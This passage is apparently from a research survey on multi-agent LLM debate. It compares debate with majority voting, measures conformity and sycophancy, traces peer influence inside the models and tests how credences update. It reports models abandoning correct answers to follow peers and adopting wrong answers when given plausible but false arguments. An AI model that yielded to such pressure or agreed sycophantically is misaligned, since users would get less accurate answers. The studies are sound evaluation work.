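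In real debates, average accuracy per agent stayed fairly flat from the first round to the fifth on most benchmarks, though Qwen's agents fell from 49% to 40% on formal logic. In a more direct test, Choi and colleagues reran the next round of a sparse debate five times from the same starting point. Across six comparisons of this kind, the average change ranged from a fall of 0.5 points to a rise of 2.3.

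The flat series starts at round one, however, when Qwen's agents averaged 54% on arithmetic. The same model answering alone got 81%. If the round-one figure describes the agents after their first exchange, as the paper's notation implies, accuracy fell 27 points before the flat series began, which the theorem doesn't predict. A drop that large may be due as much to cut-off or garbled responses as to agents persuading each other of wrong answers.

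### What the theorem assumes about arguments

In this model, "91 is not prime, because 7 × 13 = 91" and "91 is not prime" each add one to the same tally, so a proof that anyone could check has as much influence as a guess. Because the model assumes that the content of an argument carries no information, it can't show that arguments are useless. It shows what to expect if agents treat arguments as votes, and the experiments suggest that the agents often behaved as if they did.

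The result also depends on agents answering in proportion to their tallies. If each of the three agents instead adopted the majority answer it had seen, its accuracy would rise from 0.6 to 0.648 in one round without any agent considering any arguments, but the group would still do no better than the opening vote. A rise in the agents' average accuracy therefore isn't enough to show that they learned from one another's arguments, which is why the vote is a useful baseline.

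Choi and colleagues tried two rules of this kind with Qwen. One had an agent keep its answer if it matched the previous round's majority, and the other had it adopt the majority answer 30% of the time. Both improved on ordinary debate, averaging about 76%, but neither beat the 76.9% from voting. A third version used the answer key to lock in any correct answer as soon as an agent gave it, and averaged over 82%. Nobody could use that version in practice. Its score also overstates what good arguments could do, because an agent that changed its answer at random would eventually land on the right one and stay there.

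Arguments can help most when the majority starts out wrong. If each of three agents has only a 40% chance of being right on a two-option question, their majority vote is right 35.2% of the time, and adding more such agents makes the vote less accurate. In *Minority Sentinel* (2026), majority voting was right in 74.3% of 1,754 debates between three models from different companies, and a method that recognised every correct minority would have reached 84.3%. Good arguments could in principle close some of that ten-point gap, provided that they didn't also overturn correct majorities.

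Hu and colleagues (2025) prove that debate can beat a vote if at least one opening response fits the truth better than it fits any alternative. The agents in their theorem update on how well each response fits each possible truth, so a good response can outweigh several poor ones. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (Yoa, Sim and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this theorem with Choi's and treats the two as describing different conditions. This seems right, because Hu and colleagues, unlike Choi and colleagues, assume that agents can take something from a correct response beyond the answer itself. Experiments are needed to find out which assumption suits a given model.

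### Giving beliefs an upward drift

Several papers from 2026 keep Choi's tallies but give better answers more weight. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026), Zhu, Zhang and colleagues have each agent state its confidence from 0 to 10, and confident answers add more to the tally. They prove that the expected belief in the correct answer then rises, as long as confident answers are more often right. In the example with three agents, if each correct answer counts twice and each wrong one once, the expected belief rises from 0.6 to 0.663 after one round, which is better than the opening vote. If the wrong answers count twice instead, it drops to 0.535.

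Models often state high confidence when they are wrong, so Zhu and colleagues trained agents in debates where they could see how confident the others were. The training rewarded agents for correct answers and for confidence that matched their correctness.

They also made the opening answers more varied, by sampling ten candidates and choosing five with as many different answers as possible. The chance that at least one opening answer was right rose from 79% to 91% with Qwen and from 74% to 90% with Llama. But this selection discards information that a vote would use. If seven of the ten candidates say A and the others say B, C and D, the chosen five might be A, A, B, C and D, and A's share falls from 70% to 40%. Agents that merely counted answers would do worse whenever A was right. Yet ordinary debate from a varied start beat the vote by about 0.7 points with Qwen and one point with Llama,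 averaged over six benchmarks. This is some evidence that the agents were doing more than counting, although they may have solved the problem again instead of weighing the arguments.

| Average accuracy over six benchmarks | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary debate | 70.3% | 66.7% |
| Majority vote | 74.3% | 68.5% |
| Varied start, trained for correct answers only | 74.0% | 70.0% |
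| Varied start, trained for correct answers and confidence | 76.0% | 70.8% |

The full method beat the vote by about 2 points. But the training could have made the agents better at the questions themselves, so the comparison with agents trained only for correct answers is more informative. In that comparison, the benefit of confidence was about 2 points for Qwen and 1 for Llama. When Zhu and colleagues gave the trained agents opening answers from ordinary debates, those agents corrected more errors than untrained agents did.

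The evidence that variety alone helps is weaker. Across more than 26,000 ordinary debates, variety in the opening answers correlated with the gain from debate at only 0.070 for Qwen and 0.019 for Llama. In a sample that large, neither correlation is likely to be due to chance, but even the larger one accounts for about half a percent of the variation in that gain.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Self-Debate*, add a term for what an agent works out for itself after reading the others. They call this *private critique*. In each round, the agent adds m units of critique to its tallies as well as its peers' votes. The *critique advantage*, δ, is the amount that goes to the correct answer beyond the share the agent's existing belief would have given it. With votes at full weight, the expected belief changes by

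δ / (S + m + n).

Suppose each of the three agents adds 2 units of critique, of which 1.6 go to the correct answer. At its existing belief of 0.6, only 1.2 would have gone there, so δ is 0.4, and the expected belief rises by 0.4/(5 + 2 + 3) = 0.04, to 0.64. The tallies now total 10, so in the next round the same advantage adds only 0.4/15, or about 0.027. Debate should therefore help most at the beginning. Reading the same responses also makes the agents' errors more alike, which weakens the final vote. Liu and colleagues found that accuracy rose early and then fell on three of their four benchmarks.

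To increase the critique advantage, they trained a model on its own disagreements. The model wrote eight solutions to a mathematics problem, then saw two of them in random order, one with the most common answer and one with the runner-up. It earned a reward if its final answer was correct. Five agents trained this way later debated competition problems for one round. With Qwen3-8B, the accuracy of the group's vote rose from 56.7% before the debate to 61.6% after it. For agents with ordinary mathematical training, it went from 54.2% to 53.6%. Smaller models gained less than Qwen3-8B, 3.5 points in one case and 1.7 in another.

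Of the three extensions, this one gives the clearest evidence that an exchange can improve a group's answers, because the same trained agents supply both votes. But the debate also gave each agent a second attempt. A vote among more answers from the same trained model, 32 per problem on most of the benchmarks, reached 65.0%, higher than the debate's 61.6%. The debate used only ten responses, however, and a vote among ten might have scored higher or lower than the debate.

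### Equal budgets

Three agents who answer once and then revise twice produce nine responses, so a fair comparison would give the vote nine answers too. In the example with independent agents who are each right 60% of the time, going from three votes to nine raises the group's accuracy from 64.8% to 73.3%. Most of the comparisons so far gave debate more attempts than the vote. That difference makes Choi's result stronger evidence against debate, and makes the gains in Zhu's and Liu's papers harder to interpret.

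In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026) made the fairer comparison using 23 small open models. Debate averaged 84.4% on four benchmarks, compared with 80.4% for one agent and 84.8% for nine votes. Debate and voting did not differ significantly on three of the benchmarks, but voting scored 2.3 percentage points higher on common-sense questions (p = 0.011). Debate took 1.6 times as long and processed 3.4 times as many tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes), mostly because agents had to reread one another's responses.

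The debates in that study did correct errors. In a test with ten mixed teams, accuracy rose from 84.6% to 87.2% after the first exchange and then stayed level through five rounds. Teams of different models overturned 63.7% of wrong opening majorities, compared with 42.9% for teams of identical models. This is more correction than one would expect from the urn model, but taking extra votes improved accuracy at least as much. For mixed teams, debate was 1.04 points less accurate than a vote among the same members (95% interval 0.52 to 1.61).

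Giving agents different personalities didn't help either. Ferreira and colleagues told each agent to reason as a character, such as a Zen master speaking in riddles, and accuracy fell. It fell further with three nearly identical characters than with three very different ones, which suggests that the role-playing itself caused the drop. They also found that long debates had exceeded the amount of text some models could read, without any warning. Correcting this eliminated debate's 1.8-point deficit, so earlier studies with the same problem may have underestimated debate.

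Other results from 2026 are more mixed. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) reports that debate beat voting only slightly on average, with many wins and losses cancelling out. In *L-MAD* (2026), a study of legal reasoning, voting worked better for models with about 8 billion parameters, but for models with 30 billion or more, agents that had to negotiate a shared conclusion generally did better. Larger models may be better at spotting errors in one another's reasoning, though the study tested only legal questions.

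Yoa and colleagues reduced token use by starting a debate only when it seemed likely to help. One agent answers alone and consults others if its output probabilities suggest that it is unsure. On 500 mathematics problems, with Gemini 2.0 Flash, this method got 87.2% right using 1,100 tokens per question. Plain voting with seven votes got 86.4% using 5,200 tokens, and ordinary debate got 74.8% using 11,800. A vote among five runs of the selective method got 88.0% using 5,400 tokens. Its lead over plain voting, at nearly the same token use, is only 1.6 points, or eight problems, but it suggests that consultation can improve the answers that go into a vote.

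Gemini 2.0 Flash is an old model, and equal-budget comparisons of debate and voting using the strongest models of 2026 are hard to find. Ferreira and colleagues chose small models because stronger ones already get nearly everything right on standard benchmarks, which leaves debate little to improve. Harder questions would solve this problem, but the result is hard to predict. A stronger model should be better at checking other agents' reasoning, which would help debate, but its opening answers should also be right more often, which would raise the score that debate has to beat.

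## Which changes of answer are due to the other agents' arguments?

A debate can change many agents' answers without changing the group's score. Researchers have to study the agents one at a time to learn whether arguments caused those changes. In Choi and colleagues' urn model, agents count one another's answers and ignore the reasons. Researchers can test whether agents behave this way by showing the same agent different parts of the same debate.

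### Scoring agents for yielding

The simplest measures use only the debate itself. Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, ran five-round debates between two or three agents on commonsense and general-knowledge questions, using Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3-70B. They were interested in *sycophancy*, which in a debate means agreeing too readily, for the sake of harmony. They proposed three measures:

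- The *negative agreement rate* is meant to capture how often an agent gives up a right answer during a disagreement. The printed formula takes the rounds in which agents disagree and at least one is right, and counts how often nobody is right in the next round.
- The *disagreement collapse rate* is the share of debates that open with such a disagreement and do not end with everyone right.
- The *sycophancy score* comes from another model, GPT-5-mini, which reads the dialogue and rates an agent from 0 (independent reasoning) to 100 (pure echo).

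Both sycophancy and stubbornness can raise the collapse rate, because a debate also counts as collapsed if one agent keeps the right answer and the other keeps a wrong one. Two Llama agents had a collapse rate of 86% on commonsense questions, but this figure may overstate how often they gave in to each other.

Across the commonsense debates, the negative agreement rate and the sycophancy score had a correlation of 0.90. Yao and colleagues take this as evidence that agents drop right answers through superficial agreement. But part of the correlation comes from how sycophancy was scored, because GPT-5-mini had access to the changes of answer and was instructed to look for agents changing their responses to match others. A comparison with human ratings would have helped, but Yao and colleagues don't report one.

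An agent that ignored the other agents would have a perfect negative agreement rate, because the measure doesn't count corrections. Yao and colleagues' own results suggest that some willingness to yield is useful. They used prompts to set each agent at one of eight levels, from "troublemaker" to "peacemaker". Pairs of peacemakers tended to do worst, but the best groups usually included both types, not just troublemakers.

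None of these measures has a matched control, so an agent that would have switched anyway can look as though it followed a peer.

### Asking the same agent again, alone

Hao and colleagues designed their experiment around this problem. Five GPT-4o agents answered 4,900 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge and reasoning. They disagreed on 1,048 of them, and 1,040 had complete data, which gave 5,200 pairs of an agent and a question. For each pair, the agent then answered again in three separate runs, all starting from the same opening answer:

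- In the *self-reflection* run, it saw the question and its own previous answer, and the prompt asked it to reconsider.
- In the *stance-only* run, it also saw the answers of its four peers.
- In the *full-reasoning* run, it saw their reasoning as well.

By comparing the three runs, Hao and colleagues sorted the changes by apparent source:

| Category | What the agent did | Pairs | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Wrong to wrong |
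|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconsideration instability | Changed its answer when alone | 1,923 | 452 | 727 | 744 |
| Strict conformity | Kept its answer alone, but adopted a peer's answer after seeing answers only | 960 | 295 | 349 | 316 |
| Reasoning-only peer adoption | Kept its answer in both of those runs, but adopted a peer's answer after seeing reasons | 487 | 166 | 146 | 175 |

In another 1,687 pairs the agent never changed its answer, and 143 fit none of these categories. The first category is the previously mentioned 37% of changes without peers. In 29.3% of the 3,277 pairs where the agent's answer was stable alone, the agent adopted a peer's answer after seeing only the peers' answers.

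When agents could see their peers' answers, they switched to one of them in 2,141 pairs, or 41% of the total. Simply counting these switches would have overstated the peers' influence, because in fewer than half of those pairs the agent had kept its answer when alone.

Subtracting one rate of change from the other doesn't show how many changes the peers caused either, because it gives only a net figure. Agents changed 37.0% of answers alone and 46.9% when they could see their peers' answers, a difference of about ten points, or 513 pairs. In 1,094 pairs the agent changed only when it saw its peers' answers, and in 581 it changed only when it didn't. Seeing peers' answers can also make an agent less likely to change its own. Qwen3-Plus, which Hao and colleagues also tested, changed 74% of its answers alone and only 48% when it could see its peers' answers. For this model, subtraction gives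 minus 26 points, which can't be the share of answers that its peers caused it to change.

The strict definition also has a weakness, because it relies on a single control run. If an agent changes its answer 30% of the time whatever it sees, the chance that it keeps its answer in the control and changes it in the next run is 0.7 × 0.3 = 21%. If the new answer happens to match a peer's, the change counts as conformity. Hao and colleagues note that a single control may miss some real adoption by unstable agents, but it can also cause chance changes to be counted as adoption. When they put the same questions from a graduate-level science test to GPT-4o three times, 22% of the pairs of answers differed, even at the setting that is supposed to minimise variation. A second control run would show how many of the 960 cases could be due to chance.

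Some of the influence is certainly real, because in another experiment, changing only the peers' answers changed an agent's accuracy. Hao and colleagues took 250 questions on which the agent had given a wrong answer and stuck to it when alone, then wrote the four peers' answers themselves. The agent's accuracy was 5.6% when no peer had the right answer, 14.0% when one did, 61.2% when two did and 89.2% when three did. The peers gave no reasons, so the number of peers on each side must have mattered a great deal.

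### What the reasons added

Peers can only correct an agent if at least one of them has the right answer. Of the agents whose answers were wrong and stable when they worked alone, 49% had no such peer, and only 11% faced a majority that was right. The raw counts of corrections and new errors therefore depend heavily on which agents were in the group.

To allow for this, Hao and colleagues compared agents that started out right with agents that started out wrong but had at least one right peer, adjusting for how many peers shared the agent's opening answer. After this adjustment, agents that saw only answers gave up a right answer for a peer's wrong one 24% of the time, and a wrong answer for the right one 33% of the time. So agents could to some extent tell right answers from wrong ones without seeing any reasons. Perhaps a right answer is easier to recognise once someone has proposed it.

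When agents also saw the reasoning, the two rates each rose by seven or eight points, to 32% and 40%, so the gap between them stayed about the same. Seeing the reasoning made agents more likely to change their answers, but no better at changing them in the right direction. This is probably the study's most important result for anyone who hopes that debate improves answers through the arguments agents make.

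Individual accuracy on the disputed questions rose in each condition, from 36.9% at the start to 42.2% after self-reflection, 44.5% with peers' answers and 45.9% with their reasoning. In a before-and-after comparison, all nine points would appear to come from debate, but more than five of them appeared without any peers. The 487 cases of reasoning-only adoption contain slightly more new errors than corrections, although seeing the reasons raised overall accuracy by 1.4 points. The gain must have come from other agents, such as those that wavered when alone. A measure restricted to stable agents will therefore miss some of the benefit of arguments.

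Even the small gain disappeared when the group's answer was decided by majority vote. Over all 4,900 questions, the majority vote was right 76.22% of the time at the start and 77.35% after either self-reflection or a debate with full reasoning. Compared with self-reflection, the debate corrected 107 group answers and made another 107 wrong, while using 57% more tokens. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.59 to +0.59 percentage points, so a large benefit is unlikely for this model and this single round of exchange.

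Hao and colleagues also tested how far bad reasons can carry a wrong answer. They told an agent that it had given the right answer to a question, then showed it one peer with a wrong answer and varied what came with it. These are the rates at which three models adopted the wrong answer, over 500 cases:

| What came with the peer's wrong answer | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
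| Nothing | 64.4% | 20.0% | 23.4% |
| A claim that it was correct | 64.8% | 23.8% | 37.8% |
| General text that didn't address the question | 78.2% | 11.8% | 36.4% |
| A plausible but wrong argument about the question | 87.0% | 37.2% | 54.4% |

All three models were more likely to follow an argument about the question than empty text. This is evidence that, unlike agents in the urn model, they respond to an argument's content. Compared with a bare claim, empty text made GPT-4o more likely to adopt the wrong answer and DeepSeek less likely.

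There are reasons not to take GPT-4o's alarming rates at face value. The experimenters chose questions on which the model had seemed easy to mislead. In 193 of the 500 cases, the "peer's" wrong answer was also GPT-4o's own initial answer, so adopting it meant returning to that answer. The arguments also differed in length, by 100 tokens or more between the last three conditions.

A lower conformity score is not progress in itself, because telling agents to be more independent can reduce beneficial changes of answer as well as harmful ones. Hao and colleagues tried a prompt that told agents not to change their answer just because others disagreed, and to look for a concrete reason first. They applied it to the fifth of cases where a statistical model predicted that the agent was most likely to yield. Harmful adoption fell by 1.4 points and beneficial adoption by 2.1 points, with no detectable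 gain in accuracy.

### Answers fixed before the reasoning starts

An agent that changes its answer in a debate usually writes out its reasons. *Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral et al., 2026) tested whether the agent had already settled on the new answer before it wrote anything. Three copies of a model gave opening answers and then debated for three rounds. The models were Qwen3.5-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, all small enough for the researchers to study their internal workings. The 2,400 questions covered knowledge, moral judgement, and requests that a model might need to refuse. In the control condition, called *reflection*, each agent got the same message each round as in the debate, but without the other agents' responses.

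Batra and colleagues took the responses in which an agent had changed its answer, leaving out questions with numerical answers. They replaced the agent's reasoning with the opening of its final-answer line and checked which option the model then gave the highest probability. If this forced answer matched the answer the agent had written after its reasoning, they counted the change as already settled before the reasoning began.

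| Changes already fixed before any written reasoning | In debate | In reflection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 65.4% | 22.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.4% | 35.4% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 48.5% | 12.6% |

In about half to two-thirds of the changes made in debate, the agent seems to have made its choice first and then elaborated on it in its written reasoning. This is a good reason not to judge a change by the explanation that comes with it.

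If a change of answer is fixed before the agent writes out its reasoning, that is not a good reason to conclude that the agent gave in without thinking. A language model does a lot of computation as it reads, and an agent that has just read "7 × 13 = 91" needs no more working to see that 91 isn't prime. In the reflection condition the agent has nothing new to read, so a change has to come from fresh reasoning or from chance, and we should expect fewer changes to be fixed in advance. The gap between the conditions shows that the peers' messages had an effect early on, but it can't show whether that effect came from a good argument, a bad one or the number of peers who gave the same answer, particularly since the rates combine corrections with new errors.

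Two checks on Qwen replaced the deleted reasoning with other text. Neutral filler of the same length left the gap between debate and reflection about as large as before, at 47 points, so the amount of text didn't matter. Reasoning that the model had written for a different question cut the gap to under 5 points. Batra and colleagues say the effect collapsed, but most of the narrowing came from reflection, where the rate rose from about 22% to 48%. In debate it fell only from 65% to 53%. One possible explanation is that irrelevant reasoning makes an agent less likely to keep its previous answer. Many of the questions have only two options, and on those an agent that abandons its previous answer will automatically match its later one.

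### Which parts of a message move the reader

To separate answers from reasons, Batra and colleagues edited the peers' messages and measured how far each version pulled an agent toward a peer's answer. If the agent had answered X and the peer Y, the measure is

m = log p(Y) − log p(X),

where p is the probability the model gives to each option. A rise of 1 in m multiplies the odds of Y against X by about 2.7.

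With Qwen, showing only the peers' final answers raised m by 0.59, which multiplies the odds by 1.8. Showing only their reasoning raised m by 1.31 (3.7 times the odds), and showing the full message raised it by 1.95 (about 7 times). Batra and colleagues define the *reasoning share* as the reasoning-only effect divided by the sum of the answer-only and reasoning-only effects. It was 1.31/(0.59 + 1.31) = 69% for Qwen and 60% for Gemma.

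This doesn't necessarily conflict with Hao and colleagues' finding that more agents yielded to bare answers (960) than to reasoning alone (487). They counted an agent as yielding to bare answers whenever the answers alone would have been enough, even if the reasoning would have persuaded it too. The two studies also used different models.

The reasoning share probably overstates the role of argument. The "reasoning-only" version removed only the line with the final answer, which a reader can often infer from the rest of the working. It was also longer than the answer alone, and the extra length may account for some of its effect. The experiment shows that the models respond to reasoning, but because it didn't compare sound reasoning with unsound, it doesn't show whether they respond to the quality of that reasoning.

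Agents also favour an argument partly because it seems to be their own. When Batra and colleagues swapped the contents of two messages, so that a peer's text appeared as the agent's own previous opinion, the agent moved toward that text by 0.75 to 1.30, depending on the model. Moving the text to another place in the prompt made almost no difference.

They also described the peer as a tenured professor or an ordinary member of the public, with a strong, poor or unknown record on similar questions. Changing the record from poor to strong raised m by 0.56 in Qwen, 0.88 in Llama and 1.91 in Gemma. Changing the status had a smaller effect (0.08, 0.01 and 0.79, in the same order). A professor with a poor record had less influence than a peer with no description.

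This order of priorities seems sensible, because a record of being right is better evidence than a job title. But here the record was only a phrase in the prompt, which the agent could not check. If such a label is false, it will mislead an agent that weighs sources sensibly. The source should also hardly matter when anyone can verify the argument, as with 7 × 13 = 91.

Batra and colleagues also traced the peers' influence inside the models. Language models pass information from earlier text to later text mainly through a mechanism called attention. Blocking every attention path from the disagreeing peers' messages removed the whole effect in Llama and Gemma, but only 80% of it in Qwen, which also carries information forward in a running internal state. Researchers who measure peer influence through attention alone would underestimate it in models with such a state.

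### How many independent voters are left?

On questions where the agents initially disagreed, their changes of answer left 94% to 99% of groups unanimous after twelve rounds of debate, compared with about 36% after twelve rounds of reflection.

The gain in accuracy was much smaller. Debate improved on the opening vote by 1.2 points with Qwen and Gemma, and by a statistically uncertain 0.5 points with Llama. The vote used three responses and the debate twelve, although Batra and colleagues call this a comparison with equal computation. Llama was the only model that clearly did better with debate than with reflection, which had the same number of turns, and that was because reflection had made it less accurate. These figures exclude questions on which any agent failed to give a readable answer. Including them would have made debate look about three points better than the vote, because most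 of the unreadable answers came in the opening round.

Groups also agreed on wrong answers more often in debate than in reflection. After three rounds, all three Qwen agents gave the same wrong answer on 9.8% of questions in debate and 6.6% in reflection. For Llama the shares were 19.2% and 11.8%, and for Gemma the difference was 3.6 points. When the opening majority was wrong, Qwen and Llama groups both ended up unanimous on that wrong answer 76% of the time in debate, compared with 54% for Qwen and 43% for Llama in reflection. But debate also reinforced correct majorities. Among groups that went from a two-to-one split to unanimity, 73% to 83% settled on the majority's answer, and for Qwen and Gemma this share was about the same whether that answer was right or wrong.

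Debate produces more unanimous errors partly because it produces more unanimity. After twelve rounds on a sample of 600 questions, Qwen's groups agreed 99.3% of the time in debate and 83.6% in reflection. They agreed on a wrong answer 13.7% of the time in debate and 8.8% in reflection. If agreement was equally common on the questions with known answers, a unanimous group was wrong about 14% of the time after debate and 11% after reflection, which is a smaller gap than the one between 13.7% and 8.8%.

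The *effective number of independent voters* expresses how much a group's agreement is worth. Suppose K agents each have accuracy p, and we score each one 1 when it is right and 0 when it is wrong. Each score has variance p(1 − p). If the scores of any two agents have correlation ρ, each pair has covariance ρp(1 − p). As *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) shows, adding these up gives the variance of the group's average score:

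p(1 − p) × (1 + (K − 1)ρ) / K.

With n independent agents the variance would be p(1 − p)/n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives the effective number:

n_eff = K / (1 + (K − 1)ρ).

For three agents this is 3/(1 + 2ρ). It equals 3 if their errors are unrelated, 2 if the correlation is 0.25, and 1 if they are always right or wrong together. As the group grows, the number approaches 1/ρ, so at a correlation of 0.25 even a thousand agents are worth fewer than four independent ones. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) derives the same kind of upper limit for panels of AI judges. The formula is exact only under certain conditions. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) points out that the formula doesn't directly compare the variances of average errors if some judges' errors vary more than others'. This matters less when all the agents are copies of one model.

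Over all the questions with known answers, Batra and colleagues found that three agents were worth 1.07 independent voters after three rounds of debate, in every model, and between 1.27 and 1.62 after reflection. On questions where the agents had disagreed at the start, the figures after twelve rounds were 1.02 to 1.07 for debate and 1.70 to 2.10 for reflection. The reflection figures are higher on these questions partly because choosing questions on which agents disagree guarantees that they weren't all right or all wrong together at the start.

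Even the reflecting agents fell well short of three, although they never communicated. Copies of a model share its mistakes, and different models often share mistakes too. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) applied the formula to nine AI judges from seven model families and found only two effective votes. A low number therefore doesn't show that agents influenced one another. Showing that requires comparing the number under debate with the number under reflection.

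A low effective number also does not show that the influence was bad. Suppose one agent in a group finds a valid proof whenever there is one, and the others always check it and accept it. If the group is unanimously right on 90% of questions and unanimously wrong on the rest, its effective number is exactly 1. Three independent agents who are each right 60% of the time have an effective number of 3, but their majority is right only 64.8% of the time. The effective number measures how much weight the agents' agreement should get beyond the answer of any one of them. After a long debate, it should get almost no extra weight, so an observer who treats three agreeing agents as three independent sources will be overconfident, even if the debate made each agent more accurate.

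### Asking again is also an intervention

All these results depend on the control, and a control prompt can itself change answers. Hao and colleagues gave GPT-4o the same previous answers with two different instructions, and it changed 8.8% of them when asked to answer "again" and 16.7% when asked to "reconsider". These rates aren't comparable with the 37% in the main experiment, because the questions included many on which agents had agreed. All three runs in the main experiment used "reconsider", so the comparison between them is still fair, but a different instruction might have given a different split between instability and conformity. On the same science test, rewording the debate prompt lowered the strict-conformity rate from 29% to 26%.

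Whether an agent sees its own earlier answer also affects how often it changes. GPT-4o gave different answers in 22% of pairs of fresh attempts at these questions, but changed only 8.8% of its answers when it could see what it had said before and the instruction was neutral. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) reports that Gemma 3, GPT-4o and o1-preview were more confident in an answer, and more reluctant to change it, when they could see that it was theirs. The models also gave more weight to advice that contradicted them than to advice that agreed with them, in a way that departs from Bayesian updating. A control that displays the agent's previous answer therefore makes it less likely to change, while in a debate the agent gives too much weight to peers who disagree. The difference between the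 two conditions reflects both the content of the peers' arguments and the model's general sensitivity to contradiction.

Debate also makes the prompt much longer, which could disturb an agent regardless of what the extra text is about. *The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) controls for this by having agents read their peers' reasoning about unrelated problems. The experiments tested teams of ten small models on difficult mathematics and science questions. Debate used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens as self-correction without peers, and its accuracy was equal or lower. The control is imperfect because, as Bertalanič and Fortuna note, an agent might pick up useful arithmetic steps or formatting from the unrelated reasoning.

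These experiments don't include the first test proposed for the agent that took 91 to be prime, which replaces a good reason with a bad one while keeping the right answer. Hao and colleagues varied the reasons for wrong answers, and Batra and colleagues removed reasons altogether. Agents that accept good and bad reasons equally often can still become more accurate, and will pass every test of peer influence described here, even though the soundness of the arguments played no part in their improvement.

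## Can updating be graded when no one knows the answer?

A matched control can show that a peer's message changed an agent's answer, but judging whether the change was an improvement requires knowing the right answer, and nobody knows it for forecasts, disputed policies and unchecked research. Researchers can still test whether an agent's credences are *coherent*, meaning that they obey the rules of probability. An agent whose credences break these rules has made a mistake somewhere, whatever the right answer is.

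### Credences that guarantee a loss

Suppose an agent gives credence 0.6 to one outcome and 0.5 to the only alternative. It should then be willing to pay 0.60 for a ticket worth 1 if the first outcome occurs, and 0.50 for a similar ticket on the second. If it buys both, it pays 1.10 and gets back 1 whichever outcome occurs. A set of bets that loses whatever happens is called a *Dutch book*, and one exists exactly when an agent's credences violate the axioms of probability.

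In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) looked for Dutch books in the forecasts of three language models. Each of their 30 scenarios asked for credences in several related events, which had to follow simple rules. For example, a film can't be more likely to score at least 95% on a review site than at least 90%. When they asked each question in a separate chat, the forecasts were incoherent in more than half of the scenarios for almost every combination of model and rule. When they asked all the questions in one chat, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma-4-31B.

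If researchers measure a model's credences before and after a debate in separate chats, some of the difference may be this kind of incoherence rather than a change of mind. If they use one chat, the model can see its earlier figures and make the new ones fit. Filbry and colleagues think the models know the rules of probability but don't keep a set of beliefs from one chat to the next.

An agent's credences could be perfectly coherent at each moment and never change in response to evidence, so researchers need tests of how credences change.

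### The slope of change on starting credence

A rational agent can't foresee which way its credence will move. Across many questions, then, its starting credences should not help anyone predict the changes. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turn this into a measure. They record a prior and a posterior for each question, fit a straight line

posterior − prior = β₀ + β₁ × prior + error,

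and call the estimated slope β₁ the *Martingale Score*. If the agent updates rationally, the expected slope is zero. A positive slope means that high credences tend to rise and low ones to fall, which He and colleagues call *belief entrenchment*: a tendency to move further in the direction one already leaned, whatever the evidence.

For example, take an agent that answers four questions:

| Prior | Posterior | Change | Prior minus its mean (0.5) | Product | Square of the deviation |
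|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.10 | −0.10 | −0.3 | 0.030 | 0.09 |
| 0.4 | 0.35 | −0.05 | −0.1 | 0.005 | 0.01 |
| 0.6 | 0.65 | +0.05 | +0.1 | 0.005 | 0.01 |
| 0.8 | 0.90 | +0.10 | +0.3 | 0.030 | 0.09 |
| Sum | | 0 | | 0.070 | 0.20 |

The changes average zero, so the slope is 0.070/0.20 = 0.35. When a prior is 0.1 higher, the expected change is 0.035 higher. Any one of these changes could be justified, since an agent at 0.8 may well find good evidence for moving to 0.9. The pattern is suspicious only if it persists over many questions.

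He and colleagues tested six models from 2024 and early 2025: GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash, and Llama 4 Scout and Maverick. Some questions were forecasts about events after the models' training data ended. Others were statements from r/ChangeMyView, a forum where people post opinions and invite counterarguments. The rest asked whether a machine-learning conference had accepted a paper, given its abstract and reviews. The models either reasoned alone, step by step, or debated a copy of themselves that took the opposite side. In both settings, they received no special instructions, a prompt to think critically, or a prompt to argue only for what they already believed. Six models, three kinds of question and three prompt conditions give 54 scores for solitary reasoning and 54 for debate, each based on more than 100 questions.

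| | Solitary reasoning: positive scores | Solitary reasoning: average | Debate: positive scores | Debate: average | Debate: significantly positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | 18 of 18 | 0.037 | 6 of 18 | −0.010 | 0 |
| ChangeMyView | 18 of 18 | 0.102 | 17 of 18 | 0.072 | 4 |
| Paper review | 15 of 18 | 0.057 | 18 of 18 | 0.143 | 11 |
| All | 51 of 54 | 0.065 | 41 of 54 | 0.068 | 15 |

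Solitary reasoning nearly always gave a positive score, and 48 of the 51 scores were statistically significant. The scores look small, but each applies to a single step of reasoning, so the effect may build up over a long answer.

He et al. conclude from a regression over all their data that debate reduces entrenchment. The averages of their published scores support this for forecasts and opinions, but for paper review, scores were higher in debate than in solitary reasoning. The comparison is also difficult because a step of solitary reasoning is one paragraph, while a debate turn may contain much more argument.

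The prompts don't always have the expected effect. Telling a model to argue only for its existing belief should raise the score, and in forecasting it did for five of the six models when they reasoned alone. But this prompt also produced the only three negative scores for solitary reasoning, all in paper review.

### Whose credence is it?

The credences in these experiments come from GPT-4o, not from the models that did the reasoning. He and colleagues gave it the transcript, and it filled in a probability after each step. They chose this method because the confidence that models report, or that their output probabilities imply, is often a poor guide to how sure they are. However, they prompted GPT-4o for its own assessment as an "independent third-party observer", and its first credence is from before it reads any of the reasoning. The score therefore describes changes in a reader's credence,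 which may not match changes in the writer's.

This is less of a problem in a debate. The debaters have assigned sides, so it is natural to track an observer's credence, and the score measures how well a judge updates. When a model reasons alone, it could write a one-sided text that steadily persuades GPT-4o, even if the model itself was as sure at the start as at the end.

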